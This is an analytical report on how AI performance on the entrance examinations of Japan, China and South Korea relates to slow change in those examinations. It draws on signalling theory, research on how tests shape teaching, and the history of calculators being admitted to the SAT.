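# Why capable AI may spread slowly through examination-bound education systems

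## Entrance examinations, AI capability and the different meanings of adoption

An entrance examination is a test that decides admission to a school or university. Universities with more applicants than places need a way to choose, and a common written paper is cheap per candidate and fairly easy to defend to a disappointed family. In some countries, a few such examinations largely determine what schools teach and who advances. These countries have examination-bound education systems, and the usual examples are Japan, China and South Korea.

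AI systems now get full or nearly full marks on the main examinations of all three countries, but the exam papers look much the same as before. How long this gap lasts depends partly on whether closing it means pupils using AI or ministries changing the exams. A pupil can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a ministry that wants to change a national exam has to consult, pilot the new questions and give schools time to prepare.

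Examinations matter here because of washback, the effect of a test on what teachers teach and pupils study. In *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026), Song Ki-chang, a South Korean university chancellor, says that if AI marked the national examination's essays, pupils would learn to write whatever the AI rewards. Washback also means that busy teachers have little reason to spend lessons on skills that never appear on the examination.

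### Three examination-bound systems and a looser one

Japan's Common Test for University Admissions, which replaced the National Center Test in 2021, takes two days each January. Around 500,000 candidates sit it and 813 universities and colleges use the results, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026). Applicants to the most selective national universities then sit papers written by each university, which require worked solutions and essays.

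Not all Japanese students enter university through entrance examinations. Figures from around 2019 in the education ministry's (MEXT) *Current Situation of University Entrance Examination Reform* show that 27.3% of entrants to four-year universities were admitted through the Center Test and 34.5% through universities' own papers alone. The other 38.2% were admitted through recommendations or by admissions offices that consider an applicant's whole record. Japan is examination-bound mainly at universities where competition is fierce, which are also the ones ambitious schools want their students to enter.

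China's gaokao, held each June, is far larger, with some 12.9 million people registered in 2026. Most of them will get a place somewhere. Caixin Global's *Fewer students are taking China's college entrance exam* (2026) gives an overall admission rate of 80.21% for 2025, but that includes shorter associate degrees. The rate for bachelor's degrees was 36.51% in 2024, and competition for the famous universities is much tighter.

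South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test, known as the Suneung, began in 1993 and is held in November. It relies heavily on multiple-choice questions. The chair of the 2026 exam said its purpose was to distinguish among students by what they had learned in school (Lee, 2026, *Suneung designed to exclude 'killer questions,' as Korean section deemed easier*). That is hard to do in a single day, because the exam has to cover the curriculum and also spread out students' scores.

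The United States has no national entrance examination. Colleges weigh school grades, application essays, recommendations and activities, and many let applicants decide whether to submit a score from the SAT or the ACT, the two main admission tests. An American school can therefore rebuild its writing lessons around a chatbot without risking its pupils' college prospects on a single exam taken without AI.

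### From the Todai Robot to full marks

Researchers have long used school tests to measure AI. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) recounts that they began with narrow tasks such as the synonym questions in TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The best-known attempt on a whole entrance examination was the Todai Robot project, which the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo began in 2011. "Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo. In NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's directors, discussed its two targets: a high score on the Center Test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own examination in 2021.

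The "robot" was a collection of programs. Teams from universities and companies each worked on a subject, and NII counted the best result in each. In 2016 it ran the programs on a commercial mock of the Center Test that about 120,000 pupils had taken in the same combination of subjects. They scored 525 out of 950, a deviation score of 57.1 according to NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016). On this scale, which Japanese schools use constantly, the average is 50 and one standard deviation is 10 points, so 57.1 is roughly in the top quarter. A candidate with that score would have had at least an 80% chance of admission to some course at 535 of 756 universities.

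The University of Tokyo was not among the universities likely to admit the software, and its subject scores may explain why. On a mock of that university's mathematics paper for science applicants, the software solved four of six problems completely and without human help, for a deviation score of 76.2. On the long essay in the world history mock, it got 3 marks out of 20, against a student average of 4.6. It did poorly in English listening. In physics, staff had to rewrite the questions by hand in a form the program could process. Its overall mock deviation score had also stopped improving and was slightly below the previous year's 57.8.

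The team gave up the University of Tokyo target that November. Noriko Arai, the NII professor who spoke for the team, told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". This was a fair account of the methods of 2016 but a badly wrong guide to the next ten years.

LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has repeated the exercise every year since 2024 with general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT, with web access blocked, scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on the Common Test subjects that applicants to the University of Tokyo's Humanities I programme usually take. Kawaijuku, a large cram-school company, estimated that a score of 89% would give a human applicant an even chance of admission in 2026.

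ChatGPT also improved on the university's own papers, failing in 2024 and passing in 2025, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. In 2026 it scored 503 out of 550 on the science papers and the Common Test combined, with Kawaijuku teachers marking the written answers. The best human entrant to the medical track, the hardest in the country, scored 453. ChatGPT's mathematics mark rose from 38 to the full 120 in one year, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026). It still earned only 25% of the marks on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history, a weakness it shared with the Todai Robot.

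Scores on the gaokao rose about as fast. In June 2024 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave the exam papers to seven models, which averaged 81% in English but 36% in mathematics, according to Asia News Network's *AI scores high in China's 'gaokao' language tests, low in math* (2024). A year later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported totals of 683 in liberal arts and 648 in science for its own model. AI在线's *Dou Bao AI's Gaokao Score Reaches the Threshold for Tsinghua and Peking* described these scores as high enough for China's two most prestigious universities.

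In the newest results, from South Korea, models from OpenAI and Google both scored 450 out of 450 on the November 2026 Suneung in a test at Soonchunhyang University (이, 2026, *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*). The best Korean model was more than 35 points behind. Human candidates also get perfect scores, but rarely. *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions* (Jung, 2026) reported at least three likely perfect papers before the official results.

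*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a reporter's informal trial, which gives some idea of what an ordinary pupil can get from free AI tools. The reporter gave three tools 74 English reading and mathematics questions from the same Suneung. A paid version of Anthropic's Claude answered all of them correctly, and the free version of Perplexity got 71 right. Free ChatGPT answered every English question correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, and it left most of the others unconfirmed. The tools were used with different settings, so the results do not rank them, but by late 2026 the free tools were close to the paid ones in English and uneven in mathematics.

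### Five things that "adoption" can mean

People who say that schools have adopted AI, or have failed to, may be talking about any of five things: pupils using it, teachers using it, schools integrating it, the examination changing, or employers and universities changing how much they value the tested skill. These happen at very different speeds, and one can happen without the others.

Pupils can use AI without anyone's permission. Gaokao candidates already revise with it, although the examination itself has not changed. Before the 2026 examination, China's education ministry warned families about advertisements claiming that AI could predict the questions, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. Companies have moved quickly to meet demand from candidates. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all launched AI agents in 2026 to help them with their university applications, according to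 Caixin Global's *Chinese tech giants turn college admissions into latest AI battleground* (2026).

Teachers can start using AI nearly as easily. A teacher who drafts a worksheet with a chatbot has adopted AI in this sense, even if the lesson looks the same as last year's.

Integration is slower because the school or the whole system has to build policies, training, lesson design and supervision around the tool. A small example is Seoul's Chaeum AI, which proposes marks for pupils' written answers for teachers to review. According to *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan* (Jung, 2026), 66 schools used it in 2025 and more than 130 were testing it in 2026. Accurate marking alone would not overcome the major challenges that the teachers and researchers involved still saw in building trust and changing assessment habits.

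Examination change means a change in what an examination tests or which tools candidates may use. In South Korea, such change is still only proposed. In August 2026 the National Education Commission presented the president with a plan to consider written and essay questions for the Suneung, and in November the president called for a swift overhaul. Song doubts that people could mark essays from so many candidates by hand. Examinations can also change without allowing candidates to use AI. A Suneung with essays would test more unaided writing than the present one does, even though software now writes essays well.

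The fifth meaning concerns what the skill is worth afterwards. Yun Gun-su, a physicist who came first in one of the first Suneung sittings, argued in The Korea Times' *Top scorer in inaugural CSAT tackles education sector challenges posed by AI* (2026) that the test can measure learning ability but cannot show whether a student will recognise an important research problem. He would make it closer to a qualifying examination and let universities choose for themselves. A university that took this view could give the score less weight without any change to the questions.

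An exam result can also keep its value after a machine has mastered the task, because of signalling. Signalling is the use of a credential to show ability that employers or universities cannot observe directly, whether or not the tested skill is useful. A bank that never asks its staff to do calculus may still prefer the applicant with the top calculus mark, because the mark is evidence of ability and persistence. On this view, a chatbot's perfect score does little to reduce the value of a human's, provided that invigilators can stop candidates from using chatbots during the exam.

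Essay writing shows how much the five can differ. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022, and within months pupils were handing in essays it had written. By June 2026, AI models could write good essays. A Chinese newspaper gave six models that year's Shanghai gaokao essay topic, on how technology reshapes the imagination. A former teacher placed two of the essays in the highest grade and only one as low as a C, according to unwire.hk (2026). Candidates sitting the exam that month still wrote on the same topic without AI.

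Examination formats can outlast several generations of pupils. Japan's common examination began in 1979 as a purely multiple-choice test. Four decades later, the education ministry planned to add a few written questions when the Common Test replaced the Center Test, as *Japan to Introduce New University Entrance Exam in 2021* describes. It dropped the plan in December 2019, citing worries about the accuracy of marking and about candidates' ability to estimate their own scores. The episode gives a sense of the usual pace of change, though it had nothing to do with AI, and a strong enough shock might move things faster.

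### Capability dates and adoption lags

This report measures delay from the capability date, the year in which a technology could do the examined task both well enough and cheaply enough for ordinary users. The 2016 Todai Robot outscored most candidates on its mock test, but 2016 is not a capability date for the Center Test because pupils could not obtain the software and some of it needed experts to rewrite the questions first.

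The date at which AI became capable depends on the task. For an ordinary school essay, 2023 is reasonable. For the Common Test, 2025 fits better, since ChatGPT's score that January was the first that would have made a human applicant competitive at the University of Tokyo, and anyone willing to pay for a subscription could use such a model. The date for Suneung mathematics is about the same. In November 2026, *AI가 만점 받는 시험평가 방식 전면개편해야* (박, 2026) reported that a laboratory at Chungnam National University had found that models from a year earlier could already get full marks. If the tools must be free, that date is a year or more later. The 2026 results do not yet support any date for long history essays like those set by the University of Tokyo.

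The adoption lag is the time from the capability date to a stated form of adoption. Suppose that the Suneung carries its first essay question in 2032. The lag would be nine years if counted from the year when chatbots could write a school essay, or seven if counted from the year when they mastered Suneung mathematics. If the end point is instead permission to use AI during the examination, the lag would not have ended by 2032, because the new question would test what candidates can write without AI.

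The end point should also specify how many schools must have adopted AI. "Schools use AI marking" could mean the first school, half of all schools or every school in the country, and spreading from the first school to the last may take longer than reaching the first. It can therefore be correct both that AI swept through education in a year and that education will take a generation to absorb it, if the first claim is about pupils' use and the second is about examinations.

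As of December 2026, none of the three national examinations allows candidates to use a chatbot, so the lag before they do is at least three years for essay writing and at least one year for the Common Test as a whole. Because these lags have not ended, averaging them with completed lags from older technologies would understate the delay.

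## Theory: why examinations can delay or speed a response to AI

A chatbot that gets full marks on a national examination does not automatically give anyone a reason to change the examination. Ministries, universities, schools and pupils would each gain and lose different things if it changed. The most useful guides to their incentives are an economic model from 1973 and about thirty years of research on how tests affect classrooms.

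### Why a mark can outlast the usefulness of the skill

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. The employer can see the applicant's education, however, and knows from past hiring how productive people with different amounts of education were. Applicants look at what employers pay and decide how much education is worth getting. Education can work as a signal only if less productive people find it harder to get.

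In Spence's numerical example, rescaled to fit an examination, able workers produce 200 and other workers produce 100. Employers pay each worker what they believe that worker produces. Reaching examination level e costs an able pupil 10e and any other pupil 20e, counting time and strain as well as fees. Studying does not change how much either will produce at work. Employers believe that everyone who reaches the required level is able and that nobody below it is.

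Studying to below the required level, e, earns a pupil nothing extra, so each pupil compares 100 for not studying with 200 minus the cost of reaching e. An able pupil studies if 200 − 10e is more than 100, or when e is below 10. A less able pupil does not study if 200 − 20e is less than 100, or when e is above 5. Any required level between 5 and 10 therefore separates the two groups.

| Required level | Able pupil's pay minus cost | Other pupil's pay minus cost | Who studies, given 100 for not studying |
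|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 120 | Both groups |
| 7 | 130 | 60 | Only able pupils |
| 11 | 90 | −20 | Nobody |

At level 7, employers hire people, watch them work and find that their belief was right, so they keep paying in the same way. Spence called this an equilibrium because each round of hiring confirms the beliefs that produced it.

If AI makes the tested skill useless at work, the calculation doesn't change, because it never included the skill's usefulness. Able workers still produce 200 and others 100, and the examination still costs one group twice as much as the other. An employer who ignored the mark would only lose information.

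School English in Japan suggests that, even before chatbots, a subject could keep its place in an examination when most adults had little use for it. In *Possibility in Criticism*, a defence of entrance examinations, the Japanese teacher Hisako Watanabe cites national surveys from 2006 and 2010 in which only 12.4% of respondents had used English at work in the previous year. In an education ministry survey published in 2016, 18.8% of final-year high school pupils thought that learning English was only for the examination. Graduates of selective universities probably use English more than the average respondent, so these figures cannot establish that the English mark is purely a signal.

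### What changes when AI enters the examination hall

The signal depends on the two groups facing different costs, and AI in the examination hall could remove that difference. Suppose that candidates can pass the questions to a chatbot, so that reaching level e costs everyone 2e. If employers require level 7, both groups will accept a cost of 14 for the chance to earn 200. If the groups are equal in size, employers soon find that people who passed produce 150 on average, and cut their pay to 150. Raising the required level does not restore the signal, because any level is either worthwhile for both groups or too costly for both.

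The examination might survive even if it no longer gives employers any information. If employers pay 150 to people who passed and 100 to people who did not, every pupil still has a reason to spend the 14. Spence showed that an uninformative requirement of this kind can be stable.

An authority that wants to select candidates therefore has good reason to keep AI out of the examination hall, and the reason gets stronger as AI improves. The chatbots of 2024 would have helped weak candidates and misled some strong ones, but a chatbot that got everything right would give every candidate top marks, and the examination could no longer distinguish between them.

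Something similar has already happened to a written signal in the labour market. On Freelancer.com, employers post small coding jobs, and workers apply with a short proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before chatbots, a one-standard-deviation improvement in fit raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. After chatbots spread, employers valued a well-fitted proposal much less, and good fit no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

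Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. In that market, a worker's visible record explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so a university that also sees school grades would probably see a smaller effect. The results still give some idea of what universities would risk by allowing chatbots while keeping the current exam papers.

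Examiners cannot reliably spot AI-written answers either. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment by Scarfe and colleagues at a British university, in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written examination answers and gave them higher marks than real students' answers. The paper also cites the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body that moved its examinations into test centres from March 2026 wherever it had a centre, giving the security of remote examinations as its reason.

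AI may increase the weight given to supervised examinations. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) distinguishes written work that AI can help to produce from "hard" evidence, such as a supervised work trial, that people must produce alone. In its model, able people use the fewest resources to prove themselves when they rely on hard evidence first and add written work only when the supply of hard evidence runs out. An invigilated entrance examination fits the description of hard evidence well, but application essays and recommendations that teachers draft with a chatbot do not.

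Japanese universities have been moving away from examinations. Samuell (2025), in *The Future of English Teaching in Japan*, reports that about 9% of admissions now come through the admissions-office route, which relies on interviews, essays and evidence of motivation, up from about 1.4% in 2000. If chatbots write the essays, universities will have to give more weight to interviews or fill some of those places by examination again.

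Allowing AI in the examination hall would not necessarily make all candidates equal, however. Some people direct a chatbot better than others and notice more of its mistakes. If reaching level e with AI cost able candidates 4e and others 6e, any level between about 17 and 25 would separate them. But current papers stop far below that level. Examiners would need questions that AI alone gets wrong and that good candidates with AI get right, and new ones each time the models improved. AI scores on the Common Test and the Suneung have risen so fast that such questions might go out of date between the pilot and the examination.

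### When employers might stop caring about the mark

The main alternative to signalling is human capital, the view that schooling raises pay by making people more productive. Both effects can operate together. Suppose that each examination level also adds 4 to a worker's output. Passing the examination at level 7 then brings a pay premium of 128, of which 28 comes from skill. If AI later does that part of the work at no cost, the premium falls to 100. The examination still separates the groups, but pupils get less for their effort, and employers would gain if pupils learned something that AI could not do.

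The pressure to change an examination should therefore depend on how much of its value comes from the skill it tests. A medical school needs applicants who understand chemistry, while a bank recruiting historians has little reason to care what the history paper covered. Even where the pressure is strong, it falls first on employers, who do not write national examinations. They have to persuade a ministry that also answers to families who have prepared for the existing papers.

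Spence allowed that education can raise productivity. He noted that if it does so enough relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it, and it may stop working as a signal. In the example, that would happen if each level added more than 20 to output, because even the less able pupils would then study for the skill.

Employers may also find better signals. According to research by Cui and colleagues that Cetemen and Ozdenoren summarise, the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool became available on a hiring platform. Employers there gave more weight to work histories. Most 18-year-olds have no work history, but a company recruiting graduates could set its own supervised test and pay less attention to which university they attended. If many companies did so, the entrance examination would lose some of its value without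 any ministry deciding that it should. Families would probably notice only after several years of graduates had been hired this way.

AI at work could also weaken the signal by bringing the output of less able workers closer to that of the others. If the two groups produced 180 and 200 instead of 100 and 200, an examination could still separate them at any level between 1 and 2, but pupils would have little to compete for. This is only a possibility for now, and families would not take much notice until it held across the careers that graduates of selective universities enter.

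### Moving alone and moving together

Signalling explains why a poor arrangement can last even when everyone understands what is wrong with it. Suppose the required level has settled at 9. Able pupils keep 200 − 90, or 110. A level of 6 would separate the groups equally well and leave each able pupil with 140. But a pupil who stops at 6 while employers still require 9 keeps only 100 − 60, or 40, so no pupil gains by changing alone. An employer who accepts 6 while others require 9 will struggle to tell able applicants from people who gave up.

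Everyone might prefer to have no examination. If half of all pupils are able, employers who could not tell them apart would pay everyone 150, and no examination level that separates the two groups leaves either with that much. If only a quarter are able, the common wage would be 125, and able pupils would do better with any examination between levels 5 and 7.5. People who expect to do well in an examination can therefore sincerely defend it. Spence noted that coalitions could profit by upsetting an equilibrium that no individual had reason to leave. He also acknowledged that sorting people into suitable jobs has some value, which this arithmetic leaves out.

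Schools face the same difficulty. Suppose every school spends twenty hours a week on examined subjects, and one school moves four of those hours to projects in which pupils work with AI. Its pupils will probably lose university places to pupils from other schools. If every school moved four hours, the ranking of candidates would stay roughly the same, and every pupil would have done the projects.

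If a university rewrites its entrance paper alone, some strong applicants will drop it, because they usually apply to several universities and its paper would need separate preparation. The most famous universities could take this risk, since applicants will tolerate a lot to enter them, but they already get the applicants they want with their present papers. Universities that are short of applicants have more reason to experiment but less influence on what schools teach.

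Japan's recent history suggests that this lock-in is real but incomplete. After the old Center Test added English listening in 2006, some private universities added listening tests of their own, according to Hisako Watanabe. This is consistent with a central examination sparing individual universities the difficulty of going first. But the lock-in appears incomplete because universities expanded the admissions-office route without waiting for a common decision. They could do this easily because it changed the rules for only part of their intake and left the main examination alone. Even so, the route took about two decades to reach 9% of admissions.

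### How closely teaching follows the test

Both signalling and coordination matter more if teachers teach what the examination tests. Most people in education believe they do, but until the 1990s researchers had seldom checked by watching lessons. *Washback in language assessment* (Green, 2013) describes how Alderson and Wall changed the field in 1993. They criticised earlier studies for relying on questionnaires and interviews, and proposed testing separate hypotheses about what teachers teach, how they teach it and how people feel about it.

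The studies that Green reviewed indicate that teachers tend to limit lessons to material on the test and to set classroom tasks that resemble test tasks. The effect on teaching methods is less obvious, and two teachers preparing pupils for the same paper may cover the same content in quite different ways.

Green also cites Hughes, another researcher on language testing, who proposed in 1993 that people change their behaviour for a test only if they want to succeed in it, believe they know how to, and believe they have the resources. These beliefs may be wrong. In his own research on IELTS, an English test for university applicants, Green found no substantial benefit from courses focused on the test compared with broader courses in academic English, though teachers thought otherwise.

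Claims about Japan's examinations have often gone beyond the evidence. Yoshinori Watanabe, who studied Japanese classrooms, collected more than 500 claims and anecdotes about university entrance examinations from ten years of mass media. About 80% were negative, and many blamed the examinations for lessons built on grammar and translation. Mulvey (1999), in *A Myth of Influence*, disputed that the examinations caused schools to teach reading the way they did. Allen and Tahara (2021), in *A Review of Washback Research in Japan*, found 32 empirical studies from Japan, while an earlier international review had identified only two from there.

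Hisako Watanabe (not Yoshinori) argues that the critics were describing outdated examinations. By 2017, direct questions on grammar and translation made up a small part of university English examinations, and candidates had to read about 3,000 words or more at 60 to 80 words a minute. Teaching seems to have changed with the examinations. In the ministry's survey, 67.5% of pupils had learned to use different reading strategies for different purposes. But only about 30% of teachers held speaking activities such as debates and presentations, and few universities tested speaking.

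These figures fit the idea that teachers follow the test, but they are self-reported by teachers and pupils, and speaking is hard to teach in a large class whatever the examination contains. Results for writing also suggest that testing a skill has a limited effect. A growing number of universities were testing writing, yet 80.4% of final-year pupils were still at the lowest level in it in the ministry's 2015 test, compared with 87.2% in speaking.

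Yoshinori Watanabe told Newfields (2005), in *Insights in Language Testing*, that he had once assumed that new tests would automatically lead to new teaching, and that this view was "overly naive". He had found that teachers and pupils tended to blame tests for things they could not do anyway. For example, a teacher might say that the test left no time for communication, even though it contained very little of what the teacher was teaching.

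Schools may be slow both to drop skills that software now does well and to redesign lessons around AI, and this evidence suggests that changing the examination would help more with the first delay. If an authority removed such a skill from the examination, many teachers would probably stop spending lessons on it within a few years. Redesigning lessons means changing teaching methods, which tests have affected less. Green lists missing resources, lack of training and fear for one's status among the obstacles, and a new examination paper would not remove any of them.

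### Fairness, comparable scores and notice

An authority that wanted to allow AI in the examination hall would have to give every candidate the same AI. Some free chatbots are still well behind paid ones in mathematics, and if candidates brought their own tools, that difference could decide who got into a famous university. The authority could supply one model on identical machines, but in the gaokao millions of candidates would need working devices and equal access to the model at the same hours. A failure in one city would be very hard to put right.

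Scores also have to mean the same thing for different candidates. Calculators raised a milder form of this problem, since a calculator gives the same answer every year. A chatbot may improve between one June and the next, which would raise average marks without any change in the pupils. Ranking candidates only against others in the same year would solve part of the problem. But if a better model raised thousands of them to full marks, the ranking could not separate candidates at the top, where selective universities need it most.

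Authorities should also give candidates notice of changes, because pupils choose subjects and buy preparation courses years before they sit the papers, and a change halfway through penalises those who planned ahead. If an authority applies new rules only to pupils who have not yet started a three-year upper secondary course, at least three years pass between the decision and the first examination, and consultation and pilots before the decision add to the delay. Examiners would therefore have to design the papers around AI models that did not yet exist.

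These constraints apply most strongly to letting candidates use AI. An authority can replace a question that software makes pointless with another pencil-and-paper question without needing any devices. It must still give candidates notice, and if the new questions are essays, it faces the marking problem that helped lead Japan to abandon its plan for written questions in 2019.

The present examinations are not equally fair to all candidates either. *Japanese cram schools and entrance exam washback* (Allen, 2016) describes attendance at cram schools, which charge fees, as typical among Japanese high school leavers. A good free AI tutor might make preparation fairer. But a ministry will usually find it easier to defend an unfairness that families already know than one it has just introduced, so concerns about fairness tend to favour the existing arrangement even when a change would help poorer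 candidates overall.

### The examination as a lever

The features that make a central examination hard to change also make any change to it powerful. In the United States, someone who wants schools to teach pupils how to check a chatbot's work has to persuade thousands of school boards and many individual teachers. In Japan, the same person could try to get one question into the Common Test. If it were included, every ambitious school would start preparing pupils for it, as would cram schools and textbook publishers.

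Hisako Watanabe makes this argument for English. Many Japanese pupils see little use for the language, and only 17% in the ministry's survey hoped to reach a level that would let them study abroad or work internationally. The examination gives the others a reason to learn it. An examination might matter even more for AI skills, because pupils who can already get answers from a chatbot may see no point in learning to check them.

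Changing an examination can change what schools teach about AI even if candidates don't use AI in the exam hall. Examiners could print a chatbot's answer to a history question and ask candidates to find its errors. Because everyone would get the same text and a computer could mark some of the answers, this would avoid most of the problems of fairness and comparability. Able candidates would still find the task easier than others, so grades would still indicate ability. Schools would still need advance notice of the change, and teachers might respond by drilling pupils in the typical errors of chatbots from a few years earlier.

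Centralisation should therefore affect the pattern of change as well as the length of the delay. Where schools decide for themselves, new content tends to appear in a few places and spread. An examination-bound system may hardly change for years and then change in every school within one or two school years. Comparing the two kinds of system before that happens would make the examination-bound one look further behind than it is. Even when the change comes, the washback studies suggest that the new content will reach every school but will not necessarily be taught well.

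Competition for marks can speed up the response to AI without any action from the authorities. If an AI tutor cuts a pupil's cost of study from 10e to 8e, the pupil can reach a higher level with the same effort. Selective universities have a fixed number of places, so a rival who does not use the tutor falls behind. Parents who would ignore a tool that made lessons more interesting will pay for one advertised as adding ten marks. Green's finding about IELTS courses suggests that pupils may take up a tool widely because they believe it works, well before anyone has shown that it does.

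### Preparation aids and substitutes for the examined skill

The arguments for delay and for speed are mostly about different uses of AI. A preparation aid helps a candidate learn the examined skill, which the candidate must then show without help. A chatbot is an aid when it explains why a proof fails or marks a practice essay. A substitute produces the examined performance for someone who may not have the skill, as when the same chatbot writes the essay.

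Competition encourages pupils to use AI as a study aid, and examination rules do not prevent this. But because examinations are used for selection, authorities have a reason to exclude AI that could do candidates' work for them from the examination hall. Washback, the influence of examinations on teaching, then keeps schools teaching the skills that such AI could replace. An examination-bound system may therefore adopt AI tutoring faster than a system less bound by examinations, but also continue teaching pupils to write essays by hand for longer.

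Examinations discourage pupils from letting AI do their work even at home, because a pupil who lets a chatbot write every practice essay will sit the real paper without having practised. Where coursework counts towards university admission, as school grades do in the United States, the same shortcut can directly improve a pupil's chances of getting in.

Aids can still disturb the signal if they help some pupils more than others. In the worked case, the required level has to be above 100 divided by the weaker group's cost per level and below 100 divided by the able group's. If an AI tutor halved both costs, to 5e for able pupils and 10e for weaker ones, the range would move from 5–10 to 10–20. Standing out would still cost able pupils at least 50, and everyone who studied would know more. A tutor that cut the costs to 8e and 10e would help the weaker group more. The range would shrink to 10–12.5,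 and standing out would cost able pupils at least 80.

Theoretical work on AI gives a similar result for substitutes. In Vaccari's model, AI makes it easier for less able people to imitate able ones, so able people must produce more work to distinguish themselves, and this extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. Cetemen and Ozdenoren reach a stronger result for education, where the submitted work has no market value of its own. In their main equilibrium, no worker gains from being able to buy AI output, and effort falls to nothing as that output becomes very cheap. Both models assume that whoever judges the work cannot tell how people produced it, which fits homework and application essays reasonably well but not supervised examinations.

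With aids, the extra effort at least goes into learning, which may be valuable in itself. But examination marks have an upper limit, and if AI tutoring brings many more candidates close to it, examiners will no longer be able to distinguish the best of them and will have to respond. The easiest response is to set harder questions on the same syllabus, which requires no new devices and little retraining of teachers. AI could then change the examinations fairly soon, but pupils would spend even more time on skills that software can already perform.

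## Calculators: from the pocket to the examination hall

People who argue about AI in schools often compare chatbots to pocket calculators. Calculators could do part of what mathematics examinations tested, became cheap within a few years, and eventually entered some examination halls but not others. Their history covers half a century, so many of the delays in adopting them have ended and we can measure how long they lasted.

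### Cheap machines and early endorsements

In 1972 Hewlett-Packard sold the HP-35, a scientific calculator that fitted in a shirt pocket, for $395. In 1976 Texas Instruments released the TI-30, with a full set of scientific functions, for under $30, according to EBSCO's *Calculators in society*. The cheapest calculators that year cost $8, according to the historian Bronwen Everill's *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (2025). So 1976 is a reasonable capability date for arithmetic, and for the logarithms and sines that pupils used to look up in printed tables.

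Pupils got hold of calculators quickly. Suydam's *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education*, a review from about 1980, cites national American data in which 75% of 9-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or could use one. Many teachers soon used them in lessons too. In a 1979 survey of 194 Missouri teachers, 62% of those in senior high schools had used calculators in mathematics lessons, compared with 14% of those in primary schools.

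The mathematics profession endorsed calculators before they were cheap. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American body for mathematics teachers, first supported them in 1974. It did so again in 1980, and in 1989 it recommended them for children as young as five, as Loveless (2004) recounts in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*. In 1975 a national advisory committee suggested that pupils from eighth grade (about age 13) up have calculators for classwork and examinations, according to EdTech Magazine (2016).

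The public was much less keen on calculators than education professionals were, especially in tests. In a 1979 survey that Suydam cites, 50% of education professionals accepted calculators in a test, but only 22% of parents and school board members did.

### Eighteen years to the SAT

In 1986, Connecticut became the first American state to require calculators in a standardised test. Its education department gave them to eighth-grade pupils for the test (Rothman, 1987, *In ‘Bold Stroke,’ Chicago To Issue Calculators to All 4th-8th Graders*). The next year, Chicago began giving calculators, which cost almost $10 each, to 200,000 pupils. It planned to test those pupils every quarter, both with and without calculators, so that it would notice a decline in either kind of skill.

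Opponents were organised by April 1986, when the NCTM met in Washington and recommended calculators at all levels of school mathematics. John Saxon, a textbook publisher from Oklahoma, led a small group of teachers in a demonstration outside the hotel. Rothman (1986) reported in *Math* that one of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained".

State school chiefs were also uneasy. In 1988 the NCTM asked them to endorse its policy of allowing calculators in lessons and related examinations. The request led to the longest debate of their annual meeting, according to *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn’t Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988). The chiefs agreed, but added that calculators should not make computational skills less important.

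The College Board, a membership organisation of schools and universities, owns the SAT. In September 1990 its trustees postponed a vote on a revised test, partly because of questions about calculators, but they approved the revision the following month. The whole revision, including the calculator change, would cost $20 million, according to *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring ’94 Test* (Pitsch, 1990). In March 1994 Education Week (1994) reported on the first SAT to allow hand-held calculators. Bringing one was optional, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The New SATs* (1994).

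The first test came eighteen years after calculators became cheap. About fourteen of those years passed before the trustees decided, and a little over three passed between the decision and the test. Notice and preparation therefore accounted for a fairly small part of the delay.

### Was the evidence missing?

Many opponents feared that pupils with calculators would forget how to compute by hand. Researchers began testing this almost at once. By about 1980, Suydam had reported that pupils taught with calculators did at least as well as other pupils, even on tests taken without calculators. Suydam also complained that many people ignored the research.

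In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 79 research reports. They found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved the average pupil's paper-and-pencil skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to hinder them. Meta-analyses by Smith in 1997 and Ellington in 2003 found no harm to these skills, although fewer than a fifth of Ellington's studies included children in fourth grade or below.

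The size of the benefit depends heavily on whether the test allows calculators. Loveless reports that in thirteen studies that allowed them in the final test, pupils taught with calculators scored 0.43 standard deviations higher in computation than those taught without them. In fifteen studies that did not allow them, the difference was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The larger figure may partly measure how well pupils operate a calculator.

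Loveless also gives figures that the opponents could have used. Accuracy with fractions fell from 75.8% in 1990 to 55.5% in 1999 on national test questions that 17-year-olds answered without calculators. American schools changed their mathematics curricula in several ways during those years, so calculators may have had little to do with it. But experiments lasting a few weeks or months could not have ruled out such a slow decline.

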